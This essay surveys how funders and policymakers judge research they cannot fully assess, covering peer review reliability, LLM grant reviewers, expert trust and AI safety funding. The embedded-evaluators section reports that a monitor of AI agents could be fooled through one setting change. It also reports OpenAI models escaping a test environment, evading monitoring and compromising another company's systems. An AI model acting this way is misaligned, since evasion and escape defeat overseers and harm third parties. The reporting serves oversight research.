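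*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, by contrast, reports very high agreement among the experts, usually three, who judged each proposal in a large European Union grant programme. They agreed even before they met. The authors suggest that this may partly reflect the generally high quality of the proposals. If so, the agreement is weaker evidence that reviewers can tell which proposals are best, because reviewers who give nearly everything a high score will agree closely whether or not they can. One of the Norwegian funders shows the same pattern. Its reviewers' scores differed least in absolute terms but were also the least reliable guide to differences between applications, because they fell within a narrow band.

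### What averaging and discussion can correct

Funders average several scores so that less depends on any one reviewer. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average, which is the share of its variation that comes from something the reviewers respond to in common:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of reviewers and r is the correlation between any two reviewers' scores. The formula treats each score as the sum of a common part, shared by all reviewers of the proposal, and an error specific to each reviewer. If r is 0.3, the common part makes up 30% of the variance of single scores and the errors 70%. Averaging three scores doesn't change the common part but divides the variance of the errors by three, to about 23% of the single-score variance. The reliability is then 30 ÷ (30 + 23), or about 0.56.

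If the correlation between reviewers' scores is 0.3, the reliability of their average score rises to 0.81 with ten reviewers. Researchers often call 0.75 good, which takes seven reviewers at that correlation. The Norwegian funders had lower correlations and would have needed between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, but they used between 3.5 and 4.7 on average.

But a reliable average can still be wrong, because the formula counts reviewers' shared errors, such as those from a common gap in background, as part of the common signal. Suppose merit accounts for only a third of the common signal and the rest is unrelated to it. The table shows the effect of adding reviewers in that case.

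| Reviewers | Reliability of their average score | Correlation of the average with merit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.57 |

In this example, two panels of a hundred reviewers each would rank the proposals almost identically, but both rankings would be only a moderate guide to merit. Adding more reviewers could not raise the correlation between the rankings and merit above 0.58. A funder who looked only at the agreement between reviewers could not detect the problem.

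Discussion could in principle do better, since a member with the right background can explain it to the others. But in the NIH experiment, discussion seems mainly to have made members agree with the rest of their own panel. Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them, so different panels had reached different verdicts on the same applications. If members had mostly shared facts that any competent panel would accept, the panels should have moved closer together. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that deferring to authority, or staying close to the first opinion voiced, can also make a panel agree.

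British panel members agree with one another more than the outside reviewers do. Thelwall and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.38 between panel members' preliminary scores, compared with 0.24 between reviewers' scores, and suggest that panel members may use the scale more consistently. But panel members also all read the same reviews before scoring, which would bring their scores closer together even if the reviews were mistaken.

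These errors matter most near the cut-off. *Research Funding*, an article arguing for a partial lottery, observes that when money is tight, one negative assessment is often enough to get a proposal rejected. A reviewer who marks a proposal down because she did not understand it can then outweigh two who understood it.

Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, examined 725 biomedical applications with two reviewers each. They set a hypothetical funding line at the top 15% of applications by average score. Both reviewers had placed the application above the line for only about a third of those that passed, but they agreed on more than 80% of those that fell below it. This contrast is partly arithmetic, because two reviewers will often agree by chance when most scores are below the line. Still, Bornmann and Schweiger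 (2025), in *Reforming research funding*, similarly conclude from other evidence that reviewers can filter out flawed proposals but have trouble ranking the good ones. Some funders therefore draw lots among the proposals that pass a first review.

### What expertise does to a score

A funder worried about missing background might choose reviewers who work closer to the topic. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran the most careful test of how this affects scores, reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They helped an American medical school run a grant competition on endocrine disease, and randomly assigned 15 of the 150 short proposals to each of 142 evaluators, all accomplished medical researchers. This gave 2,130 pairs of evaluator and proposal. Evaluators and applicants did not know each other's identities.

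A librarian described each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team measured how much these overlapped with the keywords of the evaluator's own papers. Evaluators closer to a proposal's topic gave it lower scores, with a difference of about one point on a ten-point scale between the closest and the most distant evaluators. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, closeness itself must have caused the difference. When the team ranked the proposals by the closest experts' scores alone, the average proposal moved by about 32 places out of 150.

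Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more in a proposal, and that most of the extra things they notice are flaws. Self-interest fits the data less well, because the effect was steady across the whole range of proposals. It should have been strongest for the closest ones if evaluators had been marking down their rivals.

Gallo and colleagues found the same tendency under ordinary conditions, where reviewers knew who the applicants were. They analysed 1,450 reviews in which reviewers also rated their own expertise on the topic. The most expert reviewers were harsher than the least expert by 0.84 points on a five-point scale. Expertise had less effect on the scores that senior reviewers gave and on those that senior applicants received. Perhaps a reviewer who knows an applicant's earlier work is more willing to overlook a weakness in the proposal. The study was not randomised, and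 nearly all the reviewers knew the field fairly well.

These results do not fit well with the idea that reviewers reject good agendas because they are too far from the topic. In both studies, reviewers further from the topic were more generous. But all the reviewers were trained scientists, and those in the experiment all did medical research, so they could presumably follow most of what they read. Boudreau and colleagues warn that they did not study lay evaluators or people from quite different fields. A programme officer reading about mathematical logic may not understand the point of a proposal, which is a different problem from the flaws a medical researcher may miss when reading about a neighbouring disease.

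Another of their findings fits the idea better. They measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored markedly lower. Because such proposals are far from what anybody knows, a funder cannot solve the problem by finding an expert closer to the topic. The team could control for many other features of a proposal but could not assign novelty at random, and they acknowledge that highly novel ideas may actually be worse on average.

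Expert reviewers do not necessarily agree with each other more. Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Specialists may be more aware of the points on which informed people differ, or funders may send them the hardest cases.

The economist Danielle Li found the opposite effect at the NIH, in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017). Panels were more likely to fund applicants whose earlier work their members had cited, partly out of favouritism. But according to Gallo and colleagues' summary of her results, the members' knowledge also raised the correlation between funding decisions and the quality of applications by about 30%. Li concluded that evaluators were both better informed and more biased about work in their own area, and that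 the information improved decisions at least as much as the bias harmed them.

The two studies may disagree about whether closeness helps or hurts an applicant because they measured different things. Li measured whether panel members had cited the applicant's work, and the panel members knew whose application they were judging. Boudreau and colleagues measured overlap of topic and hid the applicants' names. People tend to cite work they have found useful, but they can know a topic well and still dislike most of the work on it. Li also studied the decisions of whole panels after discussion, not separate scores. The two studies agree more on the value of expertise, since Boudreau and colleagues also found signs that the closest experts made finer distinctions among the best proposals.

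A funder should therefore not compare raw scores without knowing who gave them. If one proposal goes to specialists and another to generalists, the first may lose only because its reviewers saw more. Boudreau and colleagues suggest adjusting scores for each evaluator's severity and distance from the topic. That would make the scores fairer to compare, but it would not reveal what distant evaluators missed. It also would not help in a small field where the people closest to an agenda are the claimant's collaborators.

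### Whether scores predict results

*Big Names or Big Ideas* (Danielle Li and Leila Agha, 2015) provides the strongest evidence that panels can recognise good research. It examines more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after controlling for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions. The panels therefore seem to have known something about the projects that the applicants' records did not show.

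A reanalysis of the same data, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, kept only the 102,740 grants scoring in the best 20%. Among these, the scores hardly distinguished more productive grants from less productive ones. Narrowing the range of scores weakens almost any correlation, so the reanalysis does not refute Li and Agha. But it covers the range that matters to a funder who can support only one application in ten.

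All these comparisons are between funded projects. The American biomedical programme with the two-day panels funded 227 of 2,063 applications, so the comparisons leave out the great majority of the panels' decisions. The funded projects with poor scores are also an unusual sample. If staff funded them because they saw special promise in them, the projects will have done better than typical projects with such scores, and the panels will look less perceptive than they were.

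Researchers can follow rejected applicants instead. Li estimated the quality of applications by tracing papers that the applicants published on the same subject soon afterwards, whether or not they had won the grant. This works when much of the research is done before the applicant asks for money, but not for an agenda that nobody will pursue without the grant. Bornmann and Schweiger cite evidence that the best rejected proposals have sometimes outperformed accepted ones on publication measures. Such comparisons suggest that panels make serious mistakes, but they don't separate the quality of a proposal from what its author managed to do without the money.

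Citations are also a limited measure of success. They measure attention from other researchers, and panels consist of such researchers. A panel that shares its field's tastes will tend to choose work that the field later cites, whether or not those tastes are sound. Citations are even more limited as a measure for an agenda with a practical goal. Open Philanthropy could not have learned from citations whether Agent Foundations made AI any safer.

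In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) argue that no one can reliably verify a judgement of novelty or significance at the time of a decision. They conclude that neither better reviewers nor more of them can remove the uncertainty. They propose, mainly for computer science conferences, that someone else check the evidence for an influential judgement before it counts towards the decision. This could catch a reviewer who gives no reasons, but the person checking may also lack the background needed to assess the work.

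### Language models as reviewers

In 2026 researchers published several tests of language models as reviewers of grant proposals. Because proposals are confidential, the tests used fairly small models that run on a funder's or university's own computers. These models are much weaker than the best ones, so the tests do not show the limit of what AI can do.

Thelwall and colleagues gave six models the main sections of 2,267 proposals to two British research councils. Google's Gemma 3 27B did best. The researchers ran it ten times on each proposal with varied instructions and averaged its scores. The averaged scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average score. Their correlation with individual reviewers' scores was 0.19, compared with 0.24 between reviewers, so the model agreed with a reviewer nearly as well as another reviewer did. It agreed with panel members much less than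 they agreed with one another, with average correlations of 0.14 and 0.38 respectively.

A funder who used the model to choose the better of two proposals would have matched the reviewers' average verdict between 57% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Disagreement among the reviewers explains only part of this weak result. If three reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24 with one another, a scorer that captured exactly what those scores have in common would correlate at about 0.70 with their average. The model also lacked parts of the applications that the reviewers had seen, which may have made it less accurate.

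Even a much higher correlation would not show that a model had understood the proposals. Sandström and Thelwall tested models on 142 Swedish applications for medical fellowships from 1994. The correlation between Gemma 3 27B's scores and the experts' was 0.33 when the model had only the title and summary and 0.24 when it had the full text, although the sample was too small to establish a real difference. A score that does not depend on the main text cannot reflect an assessment of its argument. Sandström and Thelwall call such scores "pattern-based guesses". The models may have picked up which topics and methods experts tend to favour. Those patterns can be a useful guide to ordinary proposals but a poor one to an agenda that looks unlike anything experts have favoured before.

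A better test of understanding is to damage a proposal in a known way and see whether the reviewer objects. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) devised 42 such changes to six engineering and computing proposals. They inflated budgets, removed key staff, made methods vague, deleted explanations, and sometimes altered the funder's call so that the proposal no longer fitted it. One open model from OpenAI wrote all the reviews, and it identified the damage 21.2% of the time.

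They did best, at 41%, where the proposal no longer matched the call. They managed only about 6% on changes that made the text less clear, and the model never objected when an acronym lost its explanation. Thorne and colleagues suspect that it worked out the missing meaning from context instead of treating the gap as a fault. Human reviewers often complained about unclear writing and unexplained terms. If the suspicion is right, filling in gaps helps the model follow a badly explained agenda but makes it less likely to notice a missing step.

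In one version, the model reviewed each proposal in five roles, such as a cost analyst and a sceptic about methods, and then combined the results. This found no more of the damage than a single review did. Five roles played by one model probably share most of its blind spots, as reviewers from one school of thought might. Reviewing each section separately raised the average detection score from 0.17 to 0.29. It also made the scores more repeatable, but only about half of their variation reflected differences between versions of the proposals, and the rest was noise between runs.

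Thorne and colleagues did not give the damaged proposals to human reviewers, so it is unknown whether a panel would have done better. A funder could find out by planting flaws in old proposals and sending them to its own reviewers. This would measure how often reviewers miss a known flaw, but not how often they fail to recognise a good idea.

At least one funder already uses language models to screen applications. According to Sandström and Thelwall, the Spanish foundation "la Caixa" uses models to flag the weakest-looking proposals, then asks two experts for a quick opinion on each. It rejects a flagged proposal at this stage only if both experts agree that it is weak. The experts can rescue a proposal that was wrongly flagged, but a quick reading gives them little chance to recognise a good case that takes a lot of background to follow.

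## Judging the people when the argument cannot be checked

A review panel needs at least one member who can follow the proposal. If a funder cannot find anyone who can, or finds two who disagree, she has to decide whom to believe. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other when she has no time to become an expert herself.

Goldman, a philosopher, was partly answering Hardwig, who had described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. He accepts that a novice usually lacks an expert's reasons, but thinks she may still find evidence that one expert has better reasons than the other. He suggests five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts exchange, whether other experts agree with them, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials such as degrees), their interests and biases, and their track records.

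In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) objects that a novice would need expertise to apply any of these properly. AI safety is a hard case for Goldman because the field is young and has few settled results and few experts, many of whom trained together.

### The arguments as exchanged

A novice cannot tell whether most premises in an expert's argument are true (Goldman calls such statements esoteric), and she is also badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. But she can watch how experts respond to each other. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman takes this as some evidence that the first knows more. He gives less weight to quick, smooth answers, because coaching can produce them. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outperform genuine experts who lack their skill, and thinks this helps disputes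 about climate change persist.

Concessions may be more useful to a novice than rebuttals. For example, a novice could learn from Soares's concession that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had a defect, without understanding the proof.

Goldman's method also requires someone to argue against the claimant. Few people will spend months learning an obscure agenda just to attack it, so a claimant may face no serious objections simply because nobody has looked for them.

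### Why ten endorsers can count as one

A novice might instead count how many experts endorse the agenda. Goldman shows with Bayes' rule that a second endorsement may add nothing to the first:

strength of both endorsements = strength of the first × (probability that the second person endorses a good agenda the first has endorsed ÷ probability that the second person endorses a bad one the first has endorsed)

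Strength here means the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds that the agenda is good. If the second person is equally likely to follow the first whether the agenda is good or bad, the fraction in brackets is 1, and their agreement adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. This can be true even of someone who agrees with the first person only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same for good and bad agendas.

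Suppose the programme officer in the earlier example thinks an agenda has a 10% chance of being good. A researcher who would endorse 60% of good agendas and 30% of bad ones then endorses this one, which doubles the odds that it is good. Nine more people also endorse it. The table shows how much their endorsements should change the officer's estimate if they judged independently and as accurately as the first researcher, and how much if they learned the subject from that researcher.

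| The ten endorsers | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the agenda is good |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people who judged independently | 1,024 | 99% |
| A teacher and nine students, who each back 90% of the good agendas the teacher backs and 80% of the bad ones | 5.8 | 39% |
| A teacher and nine students, who each back 80% of the agendas the teacher backs, good or bad | 2 | 18% |

The students in the middle row think for themselves a little, but the whole group is still worth only about as much as two or three independent endorsers.

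Judges can be independent even if they have talked to each other. Goldman allows that a second expert can start from the first one's reasons and still count as independent, if she then looks for objections the first never considered and would have changed her mind if they had succeeded. So the officer could ask each endorser what they thought before meeting the claimant, and which objections they tried.

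Levy doubts that an outsider can judge the answers. Scientists depend on one another all the time, usually for good reasons, and the right amount of dependence differs between subfields. But the officer can at least find out who taught whom among the endorsers and who pays them. She then has reason to give less weight to the number of endorsers, though she can't work out exactly how much less.

Agreement among people in AI safety may need a large discount. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field where a small circle of donors pays for much of the research and training, and where colleagues often live together or date. Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, one of those donors. When sceptics share a background, as Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers on MIRI did, their agreement needs a discount too.

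### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman treats a credential as another form of agreement. The awarding body confirms that the holder has mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. In an old field, many institutions award credentials, but in a young one the founders and their students may award most of them. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, according to Transformer. A place on it is good evidence of ability, but much weaker evidence that the assumptions its mentors share are correct.

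An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. He worries more about a bias that affects a whole research community, such as a habit of overstating results to outsiders to attract money. If everyone in the community has the same bias, comparing two members will not reveal it.

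Nearly everyone who knows an AI safety agenda well has some stake in it. Its supporters want grants, and researchers with rival agendas may want the same ones. Staff at AI companies face different pressures. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Levy points out that in persistent disputes each side accuses the other of bias, and a novice cannot easily tell whose incentives distort their judgment more.

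Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because novices can later check some statements that only experts can judge now. Hardly anyone alive in 2000 could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. A person who keeps getting such answers right must know something. Novices can then extend some trust to the people this person trained.

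Levy replies that when a record is this easy to judge, the dispute has usually ended already. In AI safety, no agenda has yet been shown to make highly capable AI safe, so there is no proven expert from whom trust could spread. A claimant may still have a record on related questions, such as theorems that software has checked or forecasts about next year's AI systems. The officer should ask what knowledge those successes required. For example, Soares predicted the reviews of MIRI's papers fairly well, but this required understanding the reviewers and did not show that he was right about AI.

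Levy concludes that people use Goldman's criteria mainly to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. Two people who start out trusting different institutions can apply the same criteria and reach opposite conclusions. This is a serious problem for a layperson facing well-funded deception. A funder can do more: she can interview endorsers, pay a critic and wait to see whether predictions come true. In a field like AI safety, though, she will more often learn that a piece of evidence is weak than that one side is right.

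### A field with its own publishing culture

Outsiders who cannot follow a paper's argument can still see whether referees at a journal or conference accepted it and whether strangers cited it. Many AI safety researchers do without these signs of quality and post their work on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the forum, a writer has to earn the trust of existing members, and a job in AI alignment is not enough.

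In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported the reasons researchers outside universities gave for avoiding the usual publication venues. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write papers for those venues, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to write them.

Critics quoted by Transformer think the research also suffers. Some specialists in language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models keep reinventing existing methods. Other researchers compare work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to the ape language research of fifty years ago. They note that a small, tight-knit set of authors wrote most of the papers, and that concerned researchers may read too much into what AI systems do.

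Defenders reply that peer review is slow and often bad. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Some overworked reviewers in computer science have ChatGPT do their reviews. Researchers throughout machine learning now post papers before review, and forum discussions can be quick and detailed.

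The reply is partly right. Reviewers of grant proposals agree only weakly with one another, and if referees of papers are similar, outsiders lose less than the critics suggest. But an outside reviewer reported the faulty proof in *Asymptotic Convergence*. Speed is also a poor reason to avoid outside review altogether, because a researcher can post a paper today and submit it to a conference later. The one real advantage of open forums for the officer is that she can read Lewis's objections to MIRI and Soares's answers in full, though she cannot learn there what researchers who never visit the forum would have said.

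### Reasoning transparency

A claimant can replace some of the missing signs by showing what supports each conclusion, a practice Open Philanthropy called reasoning transparency. In *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Muehlhauser, who worked there, advises authors to open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, mark the most important considerations, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it.

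He lists more than a dozen kinds of support an author may have for a claim. She may have carefully examined studies she is qualified to assess, or only skimmed studies she can barely assess. She may be relying on an expert whose opinion she cannot check, on a vague impression from conversations, or on a source she has forgotten but remembers trusting. His examples include remarks that would look odd in a journal, such as "Supposedly (I haven't checked)". In a report on consciousness, he told readers that he had held its four key assumptions before he began, so that they would not mistake the assumptions for findings.

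If the applicant in logic followed this advice, he might write that his whole case depends on one claim, that he is 70% confident in it, and that his support is his own intuition and the agreement of four colleagues who studied with him. The officer still could not judge the claim, but she would know to send it to a specialist. She would also know that the agreement of these five people may be little stronger evidence than the opinion of one.

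The stated confidence is useful only if about 70% of the things the applicant calls 70% likely turn out to be true. Muehlhauser says he has little reason to think his own probabilities about consciousness meet that standard. Some reasoning is also hard to disclose. In one of his examples, about the difficulty of making advanced AI safe, the writer says the reasoning "cannot be easily summarized" because it comes from reading and many informal conversations. A reader can tell from this how much she would be taking on trust, but not whether she should.

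Disclosure takes a lot of work too. Muehlhauser's most thorough example, a charity review with 125 endnotes, goes further than he would advise most authors to. Open Philanthropy's *Update on How We're Thinking about Openness and Information Sharing* (2016) says that explaining the reasoning behind every decision is no longer an appropriate goal for the organisation. Open Philanthropy later disclosed that its 2017 grant to MIRI rested mainly on one review, but it did not disclose the review.

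### Synthesis reports for policymakers

A minister deciding on AI policy will probably not read even a transparent technical case. She is more likely to read a summary by people who have studied many such cases. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage those risks. More than 30 people wrote it. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on a later one, as did senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The writers had full discretion over the content, so no government could veto a finding. They made no policy recommendations.

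Bengio and colleagues also recorded disagreements. They write that some experts consider human extinction a plausible result of loss of control, meaning that AI systems escape human control and people cannot regain it except at extreme cost. Others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace much of the disagreement among economists about jobs to whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people. A minister can ask her own advisers about that question.

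But the passage on loss of control does not indicate how many experts hold each view or how independently they reached it. It is also little help in choosing between research agendas, because it lists several approaches to alignment as potentially promising without ranking them.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* deals with research agendas directly. Its organisers circulated drafts to all conference participants and intended the final text to collect points of broad consensus. An agenda with few supporters, as Agent Foundations was in 2016, would probably be left out even if it were good. An agenda's absence is therefore only weak evidence against it. Nobody appears to have tested whether policymakers judge technical questions better after reading either kind of report.

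### Science courts and joint expert evidence

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more direct way to deal with disagreement among experts. Journalists later named it the science court. Jurs (2010) explains in *Science Court* that Kantrowitz distrusted advisory committees because their members often had preconceived ideas and little public accountability. He wanted to separate questions of fact from political and moral questions, and judges from advocates. Experts on each side would argue before scientists from other fields, who would rule only on the facts.

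In 1976, a presidential task force planned an experiment. Critics called the idea naive or authoritarian, a new administration took office in January 1977, and the full-scale trial never took place.

Allan Mazur, a sociologist who had served on the task force, ran a small trial at Syracuse University on whether high-voltage power lines endanger health. Mazur (1993) recalls in *The Science Court* that the opposing scientists had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly. He asked two scientists who warned of a hazard to list their factual claims, then sent the list to their opponents, who called the claims vague and untestable. The two scientists revised the list, and their opponents generally thought the new version much better. Mazur stopped there, satisfied that the factual questions could be isolated. Kantrowitz held similar hearings at two universities,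 on the chemical leak at Love Canal and on the "Star Wars" missile defence system.

In these trials the two sides disagreed about fewer facts than expected. Nobody could settle the remaining disputes, usually because the data did not exist. Mazur concluded that the court probably needed no judges, only a referee to help the parties list what they agreed and disagreed about. He also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side needed prodding.

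This is one participant's account of a few informal trials, with no measurement of whether listeners judged better afterwards. Still, the method seems to suit research agendas. Soares did something similar when he traced most of his difference with the advisers to two disagreements. Judges could not have settled either in 2016, but Open Philanthropy would have known what to watch for. A funder can also make participation a condition of a grant, which would help with reluctant claimants.

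Some courts, notably in Australia and England, question opposing experts together. The experts usually meet beforehand and write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree. They then answer the judge's questions side by side and may question each other. A 1977 article hosted by the Cato Institute suggested something similar for American regulators, in which experts instead of lawyers would cross-examine other experts. Its author knew of no agency that had tried a science court.

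Courts seldom learn afterwards which expert was right, so it is hard to measure whether joint questioning makes their verdicts more accurate. Joint questioning can also mislead a court when the field is small, because two experts who trained together may agree on something false and list it as common ground in their joint statement.

### Evaluators who work inside the organisation

An evaluator can also learn some of the missing background by working among the people she has to judge. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Independent evaluators would usually work in the company's offices, with much the same access as employees to internal systems, staff and documents. Inspectors already work on site in banking and nuclear power.

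METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several that nobody had known about. In one case, changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. METR thought this flaw would be "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so the background acquired on site evidently mattered.

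Embedded evaluators can also respond to an incident before the next annual report is published. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI models had shown early forms of behaviour that undermines oversight, but typically failed in basic ways or got caught. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment, evaded the company's monitoring and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. Soon afterwards, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to analyse that they left much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

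The company controls the evaluators' access, which threatens their independence. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies give reasons when they refuse a request, and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control over them. Companies could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings. But they also mention exit clauses that could let a company withdraw before the findings are published. Favourable reports would then be more likely to appear than unfavourable ones, so a published report would be weaker evidence.

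Evaluators may also hope to work for the company later. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join one of the company's competitors, mainly to protect the company's secrets. They also give an example from banking that addresses independence more directly. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before they accept paid work from a bank they supervised. Some evaluators have also come from leading AI companies, including METR's founder and several of its researchers, according to Transformer.

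A funder could place an evaluator with a research group in the same way. Daniel Dewey's 100 hours on MIRI's agenda were a step in this direction, and several months with a group might give an evaluator some of its trained judgement. She would probably also make friends there and absorb the group's assumptions, so her endorsement might add little to the group's own. This matters more when she reports that the group's problems are important than when she finds a defect that others can reproduce, like the misclassified activity at Anthropic. The funder could ask her to write down her objections before she starts and explain afterwards what answered each one, so that someone outside the group can judge the answers.

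## Funding rules that do not require every evaluator to be convinced

An evaluator who still cannot judge an agenda after questioning its supporters could refuse to fund it until someone makes the case easy to follow. This would protect her from funding a lot of nonsense, but it would also change which research gets done, because the case for some research becomes easy to follow much sooner than the case for other research.

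### What a demand for easy cases rewards

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) imagines two newcomers who each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when its overseers cannot check. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge. He gets some small results that anyone can see, though nobody can easily measure whether they matter for safety. He feels he is making progress, so he continues and his funders keep paying.

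To illustrate how strong this selection could be, suppose 50 researchers start on easy problems and 50 on hard ones. Each year, 80% of the first group and 20% of the second produce something a funder can recognise, and everyone else stops. After two years, 32 people are still working on the easy problems and 2 on the hard ones, regardless of how important the hard problems are.

Wentworth grants that the easy problems could be the right ones to work on. He assumes they mostly are not, and gives no figures on who kept their funding. The selection is also not absolute, since MIRI worked on obscure problems for years and then received a larger grant. If Alice has no workable approach to her problem, paying her for five more years may achieve nothing. A funder loses something only if Alice or someone else could have made progress with more time. Wentworth thinks some people could, usually those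 with about the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, and his main remedy is to recruit them.

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, the computer scientist Wei Dai (2025) argues that work on easily understood safety problems may do harm. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and assumes that they are unlikely to deploy an AI system while such a problem looks unsolved. They may well deploy one despite an illegible problem, because they do not see it. Solving legible problems therefore leads to earlier deployment, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

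Suppose companies will deploy a powerful system once they have solved the legible problems, which will take five years, and the illegible problems need eight. Deployment then comes three years too early. If extra work solves the legible problems in four years, deployment comes four years too early. Dai concludes that work on legible problems has low or negative expected value, while making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

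Several people who replied to Dai doubted that leaders wait for legible problems to be solved before deploying AI systems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders deploy anyway, solving a legible problem makes the deployed system safer without bringing deployment forward. Dai answered that his argument still applies to any problems that do delay deployment. That is true, but there may be few such problems.

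Another commenter objected that legibility comes in degrees, so working on a half-understood problem is often a good way to help others understand it. Dai himself mentions a counterargument he attributes to Paul Christiano: researchers may have to solve legible problems, such as aligning today's models, before they can solve less legible ones. Dai would then ask whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer to work on. More legible problems may also tend to be more important, in which case his advice would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work.

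Dai adds that problems leaders cannot understand are probably hard for funders to understand too, and therefore neglected. This gives a funder some reason to look beyond the agendas she finds easy to understand, but it does not help her tell good agendas from confused ones among the harder ones. Dai at first declined to give examples of illegible problems, expecting most readers to dismiss them. His follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), lists many, including the risk that power obtained through AI will corrupt human values. He also suggests telling decision-makers that there are probably important problems they cannot see. A funder who accepts this could set aside part of her budget for agendas she cannot follow, though she would need a rule for spending it.

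### Leaving the decision to one informed person

The simplest rule is to let the best-informed person decide. *Hits-based Giving* (Karnofsky, 2016) explained why Open Philanthropy wanted to work this way. A $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. If a few enormous successes account for most of the good that philanthropy does, a funder should accept many failures to get them. Karnofsky's examples of such successes include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill.

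Karnofsky thinks such projects often look bad beforehand to most people. He worried that staff would avoid a good grant if they expected trouble explaining it in public, so Open Philanthropy had them argue for grants in internal documents. Other staff explained the grants publicly later. In 2016 he and Cari Tuna still had to approve every grant, but they hoped eventually to defer to whichever staff member knew most about a cause. They would question that person about the arguments that seemed most important or doubtful, but would never require a full explanation.

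Under this rule, the officer has to understand the agenda, but her superiors only have to recognise that she understands it. The rule will not necessarily help an obscure agenda. Daniel Dewey, for example, studied MIRI's agenda at length and still had doubts.

The officer may also share her friends' mistakes. Karnofsky acknowledges that staff often have social ties to the people they fund, which greatly increases the risk of bias. He proposes disclosing these ties to decision-makers, looking for the best counterarguments, and consulting staff who have no such ties. He would still sometimes make a grant that many of his friends support and few outsiders find interesting, because refusing all such grants would mean missing some of the best opportunities.

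Her superiors will be slow to find out if they chose the wrong officer. An officer whose grants succeed 10% of the time has a 35% chance of no successes in ten grants, and one whose grants succeed 2% of the time has an 82% chance. Ten straight failures are therefore only moderate evidence of bad judgement. With theoretical research, it may also take years to tell that a grant has failed. Karnofsky's historical examples cannot show how often the approach works either, because they leave out the failures. He mentions this possible bias but thinks it is limited, because he picked his cases from a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists.

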